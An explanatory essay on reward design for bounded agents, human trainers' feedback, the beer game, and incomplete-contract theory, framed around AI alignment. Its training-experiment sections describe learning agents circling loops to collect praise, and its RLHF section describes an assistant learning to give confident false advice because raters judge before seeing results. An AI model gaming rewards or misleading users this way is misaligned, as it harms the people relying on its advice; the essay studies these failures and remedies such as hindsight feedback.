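The risk of step-by-step feedback depends on how far ahead the agent plans. A far-sighted agent can make up for a designer's ignorance about individual steps, but it can also exploit badly chosen rewards. A short-sighted agent won't plan a loop of actions to collect more reward later, which is part of the appeal of training AI systems on approval for each action. However, its behaviour can be no better than the designer's judgement of each step. How well people judge individual steps is an empirical question.

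### Rewards for agents with limited foresight

Most agents look some way ahead, but not to the end. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that would always choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that has to move in time searches only part of the game, and it may never find the best policy, which the theorem covers.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ask what reward a designer should give a limited agent. They separate the designer's goal from the agent's reward. The designer chooses a reward from a set of candidates, the agent maximises it as well as its limits allow, and the designer judges the behaviour by the original goal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the best reward for a limited agent will often differ from the designer's goal, and that such a difference brings no benefit when the agent is unlimited.

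In their first experiment, an agent searches for worms in three dead-end corridors. A single worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible. The agent can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it plans three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, every direction looks equally worthless, so it moves at random.

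Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. Repeating an action after one step earns nothing, and repeating it after ten earns 0.9. They then searched for the best mixture of this bonus and the reward for eating the worm. The bonus made the agent explore systematically, and at some planning depths it helped as much as planning two steps further. It made no difference to an agent that planned eight steps ahead, because eight steps are always enough to reach the worm.

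In the second experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but couldn't see the worm until they were both on the same square. The table gives the average number of worms per 10,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Gets a reward only for eating | fewer than 1 |
| Gets the best mixture found | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has already looked | 1,153 |

The designer cared only that the agent ate, but the agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. The best mixture of rewards weighted the bonus for neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as the reward for eating.

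Ng and colleagues intended potential-based feedback to help an agent reach the same final behaviour sooner. Sorg and colleagues made a larger change. In the worm experiments, the agent had to keep exploring forever, so they had to change its goal.

Sorg and colleagues found their rewards by simulating agents in the same environment many times, which a designer can do only in a small world. They offer some evidence that a reward can work outside the environment they chose it for. In a third experiment, the agent couldn't tell apart the two squares of a dark room. The best reward for that environment heavily penalised places where the agent's predictions kept failing, so the agent walked round the room. When they used the same reward in an environment with a powerful fan instead of a dark room, the agent ate 782 worms per 10,000 steps. It ate 806 with a reward chosen for the fan and 335 with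 a reward only for eating. But the two environments are very similar, since in both the agent does best by walking round a troublesome spot.

### Evolution as a designer

Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe the same framework in evolutionary terms in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, with reproductive success in place of the designer's goal. Economists had already studied the similar question of why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake if only descendants count in evolution.

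Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer this question with a model in which evolution takes the place of a designer. Individuals whose likes and dislikes lead to more descendants become more common, so in time the population has the utilities that a designer aiming for more descendants would have picked.

In the model, a person has one decision to make, such as whether to eat some food that may be dangerous to get. The person succeeds (lives long enough to reproduce) with probability p after eating and probability q after not eating. These probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the person sees only a noisy signal of each. Success has a utility of 1, failure has 0, and eating has an extra utility y of its own. The person eats if

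y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

The main assumption is that the person must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, however reliable the signal is. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this by comparing what evolution can easily change with what it can't. Mutation can make some people like carrots slightly more than others, and those who eat the right amount will have more children. Evolving people who are born knowing how vitamin A affects health would take far more trial and error.

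They prove that the best y makes the person undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. If the person's estimates are already right in those cases, the best y is zero and only success should carry utility. Otherwise, it helps if the person enjoys or dislikes eating.

In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the person sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the person's signal about it is pure noise that averages 1/2, so they overrate going without food. The best correction is to give eating a utility of 1/3, which raises the chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. Someone who knew both probabilities would have a 55.6% chance.

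The utility attached to a step depends on the agent's mistakes about it, so an important step may need no utility of its own if the agent already understands what it leads to. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people who like sex, and know that courtship leads to it, don't also need to like courtship. Likewise, a café owner doesn't need to reward a cook for cleaning pans if the cook already understands why clean pans matter.

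Only mistakes in close decisions matter. Suppose the true advantage of eating averages 0.1 plus half of what a person estimates. Someone who estimates 0.6 is too keen, because the truth averages 0.4, but the error does no harm because they will eat anyway. Someone who estimates −0.2 is too reluctant, because the truth averages 0. The best utility for eating is therefore 0.2, to offset this error, even if people overestimate the benefits of food most of the time. A designer who corrected the average error would discourage eating instead of encouraging it.

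The same reasoning can explain temptation. People may have good information about whether a hunt is dangerous but poor information about whether it is safe to skip a meal, because famine can follow years of plenty. A high utility for steak would stop them from turning down a meal in front of them, but it would also lead them to go on hunts they rightly think are too dangerous. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it is better to combine a moderate liking for steak with discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten. The drawback is inner conflict, as when someone eats the steak and wishes they had never entered the restaurant.

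Feedback that adjusts to an agent's past behaviour can create another conflict. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) study agents whose utilities adjust to past experience. An agent who expects the adjustment may act differently now to influence it, just as a cook might work slowly this week if a fast week would raise next week's target. Robson and Samuelson argue that evolution may have reduced this problem by separating the utility that drives choices from the utility people experience, which would explain why people routinely overestimate how much their choices will affect their happiness.

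These models don't require anyone to foresee anything, because selection tests utilities on huge numbers of individuals over many generations. They also assume that the environment's odds stay fixed. A human designer rarely has that many trials, and if the odds change, utilities that suited the old ones can do harm. For example, a strong appetite was useful when food was scarce, but many people now struggle not to overeat.

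### Giving up too soon

A single learner also has far fewer trials than a population. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, study learners who repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. Such a learner will keep choosing an option they overrate and so discover the mistake, but if bad luck leads them to underrate an option, they will stop choosing it and never find out. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, and show that it biases learning against risky options and new ones.

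Suppose a cook has an old recipe that always scores 0 with customers. A new recipe scores +4 or −2 with equal chance, so on average it is better by 1. The cook keeps making the new recipe as long as its total score is at least 0, and otherwise goes back to the old one for good. Half of all cooks would give up after the first attempt. If q is the chance of giving up sooner or later, then

q = 1/2 + 1/2 × q³

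because a cook whose first score is +4 has to slip down three levels of 2 points before giving up. The solution is about 0.62. So 62% of cooks would end up abandoning the better recipe, and an observer might conclude that cooks dislike risk. If the new recipe scored a steady +1, none would abandon it. A recipe that takes practice has an additional disadvantage, since its worst results come first.

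Denrell and March find that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias. A cook who gives up on a recipe only when its total score falls below −4 would abandon it with probability 0.62³, or about 24%. But patience leads to larger losses when an option really is bad. If a recipe scores −2 every time, the patient cook loses 6 points before stopping, while the impatient one loses only 2.

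An owner who praises each good dish and criticises each bad one can make the bias stronger. The cook learns quickly from every result and soon makes only dishes that happened to go well early on. The owner never sees the others again, so the feedback will seem to have been right. A bonus for neglected actions, like the one in the worm experiments, would bring the cook back to the new recipe, and the owner could offer it without knowing whether the recipe was any good. But the bonus would also reward the cook for retrying dishes that had failed for good reason, including one that made customers ill.

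## How well do people foresee the long-run effects of their own feedback?

A restaurant owner who writes down a bonus for the cook can work out beforehand what it will encourage. But people often give feedback more loosely, praising or scolding as they watch, and the long-run effect is the combined result of those responses. Researchers have tested how well people anticipate this effect, mostly with tasks simple enough that the researchers can calculate it.

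### Rewarding a program as it learns

People who train programs tend to give more reward than punishment. In an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers did so in the first quarter of the session, when the program was generally at its worst. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found the same for 45 of 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill, including the trainers of eight Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

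This generosity can create the kind of loop described earlier, in which an agent gets more reward by stepping back and forth than by reaching its goal. Knox and Stone first looked for such loops in the records of 19 people who had trained the hill-driving program. They used each person's responses to build a model that predicted how much reward that person would give for any action. They then had new programs learn from the models, with discount factors ranging from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, where later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

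At a discount factor of 1, the programs ended up failing to reach the top within the 400 steps allowed, whichever of the 19 models they learned from. At 0.99, they failed with 18. Yet with every model, a program collected more predicted reward at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing programs, and all five were going in circles.

The original trainers had been teaching a short-sighted program, so they might have treated a far-sighted one differently. To check this, Knox and Stone had 42 people train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, using one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1. Each robot had one of five discount factors, and training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Robots with higher discount factors were less successful.

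The trainers did adapt. Most of those whose robots had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. But for 35 of the 42 trainers, the model of their rewards still contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, which a robot with a discount factor of 1 would choose over any route that ended at the water. At each discount factor, every robot that never found the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any robot that did.

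Each group had only seven to ten people, and Knox and Stone caution that other instructions or other values for the keys might change the results. Not all 35 trainers failed, because some had short-sighted robots.

### Changing the task instead of the trainer

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that a small change to the task removed most of the problem. In the first version, reaching the water ended the attempt, so the robot could receive no more reward. In the new version, reaching the water sent the robot straight back to the start, and it could keep receiving reward.

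The agent in the earlier example stood two squares from its goal, got 1 for each step towards it and had a discount factor of 0.9. If there is no prize for arriving and the task ends at the goal, going straight there returns 1.9, compared with about 5.26 for stepping back and forth. If the agent instead goes back to the start each time it arrives, going straight earns 1 on every step and returns 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the same praise from the trainer now makes doing the task the best choice.

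With 107 trainers, robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone took the robots that had reached the water five times and blocked their usual route two squares before the end. Nine of the 19 most far-sighted robots, which had a discount factor of 0.99, found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. A short-sighted robot learns only which steps its trainer likes, and that doesn't help it when those steps stop working.

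This repair required the robot to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step, and few real problems are small enough for that. When Knox and Stone used a planning method that mostly updated squares near the robot's current position, the median robot took 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the original method. They suspect that generous praise was again the cause. Squares the robot had visited had positive values, while unvisited squares still had a value of zero, so the robot stayed where people had already praised it.

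### Praise as a message

The trainers may have been giving feedback meant for a different kind of learner. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, compares a learner that tries to collect praise with one that treats praise as evidence of what the teacher wants.

Suppose a dog on one square of a garden path doesn't know whether its owner wants it to go left or right, and thinks each is equally likely. It expects the owner to praise a correct step 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. It goes right and gets praise, so by Bayes' rule the chance that right is correct rises to 90%. If the owner praises the same step again, the chance rises to 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 99%. Further praise makes the dog more certain but gives it no reason to turn round and repeat the step, because turning round is a wrong step.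 A dog that wants to collect biscuits does have a reason to turn round if it gets another biscuit each time it repeats the step.

Ho and colleagues tested which of these learners people's feedback suits. In their task, a virtual dog had to cross a three-by-three grid of tiles from the bottom left to a house at the top right. It had to follow a path along the left and top edges and stay out of the garden, which covered the other four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs, which took one step apiece. They responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats.

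One loop goes up twice, right once, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. A teacher who gives 1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one gives this loop a total of 4 − 2 = 2, because coming out of the garden counts as correct. Participants' feedback for the loop totaled 1.20 on average. Ho and colleagues also asked them which mixtures of shocks, scolding, praise and treats a dog would prefer to nothing. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat.

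About two fifths of them had rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and a similar number had rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Both patterns allow loops. Whether the feedback was physical or verbal made little difference. Among another 80 people, 36 of the 40 who gave only physical feedback created a loop, as did 35 of the 40 who gave only verbal feedback.

A trainer might give generous rewards at first and plan to reduce them later. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed people a single dog that improved over several days regardless of their feedback. Rewards for the steps along the path fell over time, and after seven perfect days the average total for the six-step loop was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But people still rewarded each correct step, and other loops with a positive total could have remained.

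The most informative experiments used programs that learned from the feedback. In each of three versions, 180 people each trained one of six programs for ten simulated days. The program appeared as a dog in two versions and as a four-year-old boy in the third. Four of the programs maximised reward and two treated it as a message. All six generally learned to stay on the path, but people consistently taught only the two message-reading programs to finish the task. The four that maximised reward kept moving around on the path, where they continued to receive praise.

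The people training the maximisers could see this happening but did not reduce the rewards for steps along the path. In two of the three versions, they gave slightly more reward to some programs that exploited those rewards. The task was teachable, since a simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house eventually succeeded with all six programs.

People's first responses should not count as a failure of foresight, because most learners they have taught are children and other adults, who do interpret praise. In experiments on punishment, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. With the maximisers, people failed to correct their feedback and kept sending the same message to a learner that did not interpret it as a message.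 Ho and colleagues did not tell participants how the programs learned, so it is unknown how many would have changed their feedback if they had known.

### The beer game

In the training experiments, the learner responded at once. Many people who control something must keep acting while they wait for the results. The best-known experiment on this kind of delay is the beer distribution game, which John Sterman analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman notes that comparatively little experimental work had examined how individual decisions produce the behaviour of a whole industry or economy.

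Four players each run one business in a beer supply chain, either the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory. Each week they fill the orders they have received and order more from the next player up the chain. Beer usually arrives about four weeks after they order it. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

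In the eleven games Sterman analysed, that one change led to large swings in orders. On average, the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, compared with a benchmark of $204. Sterman calculated the benchmark by finding the version of a simple ordering rule that would have cost least given what customers actually ordered. The players did not know those orders in advance, so some of the tenfold difference comes from the benchmark's use of hindsight rather than from the players' mistakes.

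To find the mistakes, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders: the player orders what they expect to sell, plus a correction for the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. A sensible player reduces that gap by the amount of beer already on the way. On average, the players counted only about a third of that beer.

Suppose a retailer wants 12 more cases of beer in stock, and deliveries take four weeks. The table shows how much extra beer the retailer orders before any of it arrives, depending on how much of the beer already on order they take into account.

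| Share of beer on the way that the retailer counts | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| One third | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |

The retailer who ignores beer that has been ordered but not yet delivered ends up with 36 cases too many and then stops ordering. The wholesaler sees orders surge and then collapse, makes the same mistake, and passes a larger surge and collapse on to its own supplier. After the game, Sterman's players mostly blamed the customers, because they wrongly believed that customer orders had risen and fallen.

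Teams have produced these swings many times since. In ten years of games with more than 270 agricultural managers and students, players did worse than Sterman's had. But later versions of the game suggest that ignoring beer that has been ordered but not yet delivered is only part of the explanation. Croson, Donohue, Katok and Sterman (2014) kept customers' orders constant and told everyone so, and the players' orders still swung. A player in that game has no reason to worry about changes in customer demand, but may reasonably worry that the other players will order erratically, and keep extra stock to be safe. Each player, like the café owner, then has to predict what other people will do.

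### Stocks, flows and simulated towns

Some people also make mistakes when they have nothing to manage and no one else to predict. In 2009, Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman published experiments that used a graph of how many people enter and leave a department store each minute. Nearly everyone can tell from the graph when the most people entered, but far fewer can tell when the most people were inside.

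Suppose 10, 12, 8 and 6 customers enter a café in four successive minutes, and 4, 6, 7 and 9 leave. The number inside changes by +6, +6, +1 and −3. Most customers arrive in the second minute, but the café is fullest at the end of the third, because it keeps filling as long as more people arrive than leave. Many of Cronin and colleagues' participants instead assumed that the number inside rises and falls with the number arriving. Clearer displays, fewer figures and more familiar settings did not remove the error, and people with technical training made it too.

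An owner who thinks this way would expect a stock of eggs to fall as soon as deliveries start to fall, even if deliveries still exceeded sales. This may be one reason people react too late to a build-up, although we can't tell from their answers to a question about a graph how they would behave in a café they could see filling.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave people much larger systems to manage. In one simulation, 12 participants had full power over Tanaland, an imaginary region in Africa, for ten years. Most improved the food supply and medical care, and for a while their policies seemed to work. But the population was growing by a steady percentage while the food supply grew by roughly fixed amounts, and famine usually followed. In another simulation, 48 people each served as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years, and some did well while others ruined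 the town.

Dörner found that the successful mayors asked more questions about why things happened and checked their assumptions more often. The unsuccessful ones tended to jump from one problem to another, or to concentrate on a detail they could handle. These descriptions are useful, but they don't establish what caused success. Unlike the beer game, Dörner's simulations also had no calculated best result to compare players against. They were built on his team's beliefs about how towns and regions work, so a player with different beliefs could have been right about real towns and still have done badly in the simulation.

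Dörner's simulations are the closest of these tasks to a large world, since the players couldn't list everything that Tanaland or Lohhausen contained. The training experiments, the beer game and the department store problem were small worlds. A trainer could see the whole grid, and a beer player knew the delivery times and had placed the orders. Participants only had to add up the effects of things they already knew about, and they often did it badly. These experiments therefore can't measure how people handle the unforeseen, but they give little reason to expect people to foresee where their feedback leads when they are also missing important facts.

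### What practice, speed and experience improve

Most players in these experiments were new to the task. When Sterman later had people manage a simulated new product through several rounds of boom and bust, their average results improved with practice. But when their decisions had strong delayed effects, they still fell far short of what was possible, and practice did not reduce that handicap. They seem to have adjusted their rules of thumb without learning how the market worked.

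Changing the conditions can help more than repeating the game, without requiring people to become generally better at foresight. Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004) found that shorter delays lowered costs in a version of the beer game. Croson and Donohue (2006) found that orders swung less when players could see each other's stock. Wu and Katok (2006) trained players in how the system worked, which improved their understanding but lowered costs only if the players could also talk to each other. In the stock-and-flow problems, Fischer and Gonzalez (2016) got better answers by encouraging people to look at the overall pattern before individual points.

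The evidence on experts is mixed. Dörner had students and experienced business executives run Moro, a simulated region of semi-nomadic cattle herders in West Africa. Drilling wells lets the herds grow, until the groundwater runs low and the cattle strip the pasture. The executives did clearly better than the students, although they knew no more about herding. But Erling Moxnes (1998) had 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fishing industry and its government agencies, manage a simulated fish stock. Each had sole rights to the fish, so nobody needed to race a competitor. On average they still built fleets 60% too large and left the stock 15% below its best level. Their experience of fishing hadn't taught them how a stock they can't see responds to a fleet, perhaps because they rarely get to observe that response clearly in real fisheries.

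Real managers also have colleagues, records and ordering software, and firms that make the beer players' mistake every year may go out of business. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007) looked for the game's swings in US industry data. They found that wholesalers' purchases varied more than their sales, but this was not generally true of retailers or most manufacturers. Industry averages can hide swings in single firms, and a firm with seasonal sales has good reason to smooth its orders. Still, the tenfold excess cost in the classroom is poor evidence that businesses lose money on that scale.

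Real tasks are harder in other ways. A player in the beer game sees the result of an order within a few weeks of game time and can play again the same afternoon. A government that trains teachers or a company that changes its bonuses may wait years for results, while many other things change. If people learn slowly from quick, clear results, there is no obvious reason to expect them to learn faster from slow, confused ones. Laboratory experiments probably overstate the mistakes of organisations that repeat a decision often and understate those of people who make it once.

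### Judging advice before and after its results

Developers often train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the assistant learns to give answers that earn high ratings. Raters usually judge an answer before acting on it, so the rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the answer itself can influence that expectation. If people find it hard to predict results, a designer can collect feedback that doesn't require them to.

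Suppose a café owner asks an assistant which of two fridges to buy. The cheap one has a 40% chance of keeping eggs cold enough, and is worth 10 to the owner if it does and −5 if it doesn't. The more expensive one will certainly work and is worth 4. The cheap fridge is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1 on average, so the assistant should recommend the more expensive one.

| Answer | What the owner expects when rating it at once | What the owner gets on average |
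|---|---|---|
| "The cheap one will work" | 10 | 1 |
| "I can't confirm that the cheap one will work, so buy the dearer one" | 4 | 4 |

An owner who trusts the assistant and rates its answer immediately will prefer the false one, even if the owner is careful, because the assistant is their source of information. Training the assistant on enough of these ratings will make it give confident answers even when it lacks the information to support them. An owner who rates the answer after using the fridge will, on average, prefer the honest one.

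*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, 2025) tests a way to get this second kind of rating without the wait. Before rating an answer, the judge sees a simulated account of what happens after someone follows the advice. The researchers compared this with ordinary immediate feedback on an assistant's advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A language model acted as the customer in the simulations, and the researchers also ran experiments with people. Assistants trained on hindsight feedback gave advice that served users significantly better, and users remained highly satisfied.

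The comparison tests foresight well because the judges have the same goals in both conditions but differ in what they know about the result. It suggests that much of the harm came from asking them too early. A language model acting as judge has the same difficulty as a person in predicting a result from the advice alone, so replacing human raters with AI ones would not by itself solve the problem. But agreement between a simulated customer and a simulated result is weaker evidence than the experiments with people, since both simulations may leave out the same things.

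Hindsight can also mislead. In the example, the cheap fridge works 40% of the time, and an owner who got lucky would give the false answer a high rating. Such luck averages out over many ratings, but people tend to draw conclusions from just a few. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) found that people judged the same medical decision to be worse when it turned out badly, even though the doctor could not have known the result. A judge who sees only one result may punish a good risk, as the unlucky cook did by abandoning the better recipe.

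A short simulation can show the result of choosing a fridge. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long processes in which one effect leads to another, and proposes simulations that adapt to what users do. These would help with delays like those that defeated the beer players, but they would have the same limit as the planners' model of the sea wall. If neither the judge nor the simulator has ever connected eggs with salmonella, the owner's simulated first month with the cheap fridge will include no sick customers, and the judge will rate the advice as highly in hindsight as in advance.

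## How can a principal contract for outcomes that nobody can list?

A café owner who can't foresee where day-to-day feedback will lead might try to set the terms in advance with a contract. Economists call the party who wants something done the principal and the party who acts for it the agent. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe the ideal, a complete contingent contract, as an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world.

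A contract that sets a payment for every outcome amounts to Savage's table with payments filled in, so it needs a small world, where every outcome can be listed in advance. Even simple contracts have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the promise includes neither exception.

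Some gaps in a contract exist because nobody thought of a state, and others because writing it down would have cost too much. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, add that the parties may be unable to describe a state precisely enough for a court to check later whether it occurred.

When people can't list every outcome, they often leave some terms of the contract open. In Hart and Moore's *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (2004), an impresario and a pianist sign a contract for a concert a year ahead. They might fix the date now, for example, and agree to choose the music later. The question is then who will have the stronger position when they settle the open terms.

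### The right to decide everything else

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and then Hart and John Moore (1990), argued that parties can provide for outcomes they cannot list by agreeing on who owns the assets involved. An asset's owner has what economists call a residual control right, the right to decide on any use of the asset that no contract covers. The parties can assign this right without listing the decisions it will apply to.

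Suppose a baker can spend 6 on learning to make bread that suits a particular café. A court can't verify what the baker has learned, so a contract can't reward it. Supplying the café will create 20 in value if the baker has learned and 10 if not. Neither side knows yet what the café will need, so they will bargain over the price on the day. Each will get what they would have had if the talks failed, plus half of what the agreement adds.

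The result depends on who owns the oven. If the café owns it and the talks fail, the café can let someone else bake there, which is worth 4, and the baker gets nothing. If the baker owns it and the talks fail, the café gets nothing and the baker sells bread elsewhere, for 12 after learning or 4 otherwise.

| Owner of the oven | Baker gets without learning | Baker gets after learning | Gain from learning |
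|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0 + (10 − 4)/2 = 3 | 0 + (20 − 4)/2 = 8 | 5 |
| Baker | 4 + (10 − 4)/2 = 7 | 12 + (20 − 12)/2 = 16 | 9 |

Learning costs 6, so the baker will learn only if the baker owns the oven. That ownership raises the total value, net of the cost, from 10 to 14. If the café owns the oven at the start, the café gains by selling it at any price above 3, and the baker gains by buying it at any price below 7.

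If the café's investment mattered more, the same reasoning would favour leaving the oven with the café. Ownership strengthens the owner's reason to invest and weakens the other side's, so it should go to the side whose investment matters more. Economists use this argument to explain why a firm sometimes buys its supplier instead of signing a contract with it.

### Foreseeing payoffs without describing events

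The baker can't say what the café will need, but knows that learning will be worth 9 to an owner and 5 to anyone else. Maskin and Tirole (1999) object to assuming both in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, arguing that people who can forecast their payoffs this accurately can often do just as well as if they could describe every state.

In their simplest case, suppose the café will want one particular kind of loaf on the day, and any other will be worthless to it. Under the contract, the baker proposes a loaf that day, and the café either accepts it and pays 20 or rejects it and pays nothing. The café will accept only a loaf worth 20, so to be paid, the baker has to learn which loaf it wants and propose that one. The two can divide the net value of 14 as they like through a payment when they sign. Nobody has to describe the loaf beforehand, and it no longer matters who owns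 the oven.

In more complicated cases, the parties may not know what the right loaf will be worth, and a court can't find out. Maskin and Tirole's general procedure goes like this:

1. When they sign, the parties list the payoffs that might arise, as bare numbers, and agree on the payoffs they want in each case.
2. They invest, and the state occurs. Both of them can see it.
3. One party announces which actions are now possible and what each is worth to both sides.
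4. The other party either accepts the announcement, and they carry out the action that gives the agreed payoffs, or challenges it.

A challenge has to expose a lie without any outside evidence about what the loaf is worth. Suppose the café claims that a loaf is worth 12 to it when it is worth 20. The baker challenges the claim, and the café must immediately pay the baker a large fine. The baker then offers the café a choice between the loaf and 13 in cash. A café that valued the loaf at 12 would take the cash. This one prefers the loaf, which proves that it lied. If it had taken the cash, the challenge would have failed, and the baker would have owed a third party twice the fine. So neither side has a reason to lie or make a false challenge, and neither ever pays a fine.

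Maskin and Tirole prove that this works under certain conditions, and give examples where it doesn't. In one, a worker makes an object that turns out blue if the worker tried hard and red if not. The colour doesn't affect the object's value. If the parties had foreseen the colours, they could have agreed on full pay for a blue object, which would have protected the worker from bad luck with its quality. If they hadn't, they can't bring the colour in later, because it doesn't affect what either of them wants. They have to base pay on quality, so the worker bears the risk. The parties may therefore need to include evidence about effort in the contract from the start, even if they can describe the goods later.

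The conditions hold in nearly all the models that economists had used to study incomplete contracts. Maskin and Tirole don't expect anyone to adopt their procedure. They object that these models assume people who can forecast payoffs perfectly yet fail to write a contract that uses those forecasts. In his survey *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Tirole calls this a tension between assuming rationality and assuming that contracts are costly to write.

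### Renegotiation and complexity

The threats in these contracts work only if the parties would carry them out. Suppose the baker has learned and proposes the right loaf, but the café rejects it. The contract then rules out a sale, which wastes a value of 20. Both sides would rather make a new deal, and if neither has an alternative, they will split the 20 evenly. A baker who foresees this expects 10 after learning and 5 otherwise. The gain from learning is again only 5, so the baker doesn't learn. The fines have a similar weakness, since two people about to pay a large sum to a third party would rather share it.

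Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with a model that they say gives incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation. The model assumes that the parties cannot promise not to renegotiate. Ilya Segal (1999) showed that complexity makes the problem worse. If the contract lets the baker choose the loaf, the baker can threaten to deliver a cheap and useless one, and if it lets the café choose, the café can demand one that is ruinously expensive to make. Whoever chooses can then charge the other for dropping the threat. As the number of possible goods grows, the best contract becomes hardly better than no contract.

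Maskin and Tirole reply that rational people could find ways to bind themselves. For example, a contract could let either party collect a large penalty from the other by revealing a second, secret contract. They also show that renegotiation does little harm in these models, including Segal's, if people dislike risk even slightly. A failed challenger has to toss a coin with the other side for a huge sum instead of paying a fine to a third party. A challenger who dislikes risk will want to avoid this bet. But the bet is worth nothing on average to an opponent who doesn't mind risk, so the opponent has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. Maskin defends the same conclusion in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002).

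This argument requires unlimited stakes, and a baker with a small business can't pay an unlimited sum. Evidence also suggests that people don't react to fines as the theory assumes. Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening (2021) tested such contracts in the laboratory and found that participants retaliated against partners who challenged them, even when the challenge was justified.

The other puzzle is how people could know the payoff from an event they can't describe. *Unforeseen Contingencies*, by Nabil Al-Najjar, Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli, shows that this is at least coherent. In their model, two people share a risk, and their contract can mention only finitely many features of a state. The ideal payment depends on the features so intricately that no finite description approximates it well, but both people can still calculate what they expect to gain or lose. Similarly, the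 building firm mentioned earlier knew what surprises cost it on average, although it couldn't predict the next one.

But the firm learned that figure from 200 past contracts, whereas a café owner who has never heard of salmonella has no figure for what it might cost. Maskin and Tirole's contract still requires a complete list, of payoffs instead of events, so it works in a small world of payoffs. If a payoff arises that nobody listed, the contract has no provision for it.

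This limitation also weakens the argument for ownership, because in a large world the baker can't calculate that learning will be worth 9. But whoever owns the oven can still respond to a surprise without first getting the other side's agreement. That is a reason to give ownership to the party most likely to understand the surprises, even if nobody can say how much it is worth.

### Paying to find the gaps

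People can make a contract more complete by thinking harder before they sign it. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) assumes that this thinking uses resources, and that the parties are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware".

Suppose a café owner orders a counter built to a standard plan. The plan has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would make the counter worth 50 less to the café. Correcting the plan before signing costs nothing extra, but altering the finished counter costs 10. If the flaw appears after delivery, fixing it creates a gain of 50 − 10 = 40. The builder is in a position to demand half of this gain, so the owner pays 20 on top of the 10 for the work.

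An architect offers to check the plan for a fee of 4 and is certain to find any flaw. The check saves the owner and the builder together 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, which is less than the fee. But the owner also wants to avoid paying the extra 20. An owner who orders a corrected plan loses the discount of 5 on the standard plan, which the builder offers because it expects to make some money from later changes. If the builder doesn't expect a check, the owner gains 0.2 × (10 + 20 − 5) = 5 on average from having one, which is more than the fee, so the owner hires the architect.

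A contract can therefore be too complete, because some of the thinking that goes into it only stops one side from taking money from the other. It can also be too incomplete, because one side may refuse to pay for a check that is worth its fee to the two of them together. If altering the finished counter costs 45, the check saves them 9 on average, but the owner gains only 8.5 and would refuse to pay an architect who charged 8.75. Tirole also predicts that businesses that deal with each other repeatedly will write less complete contracts.

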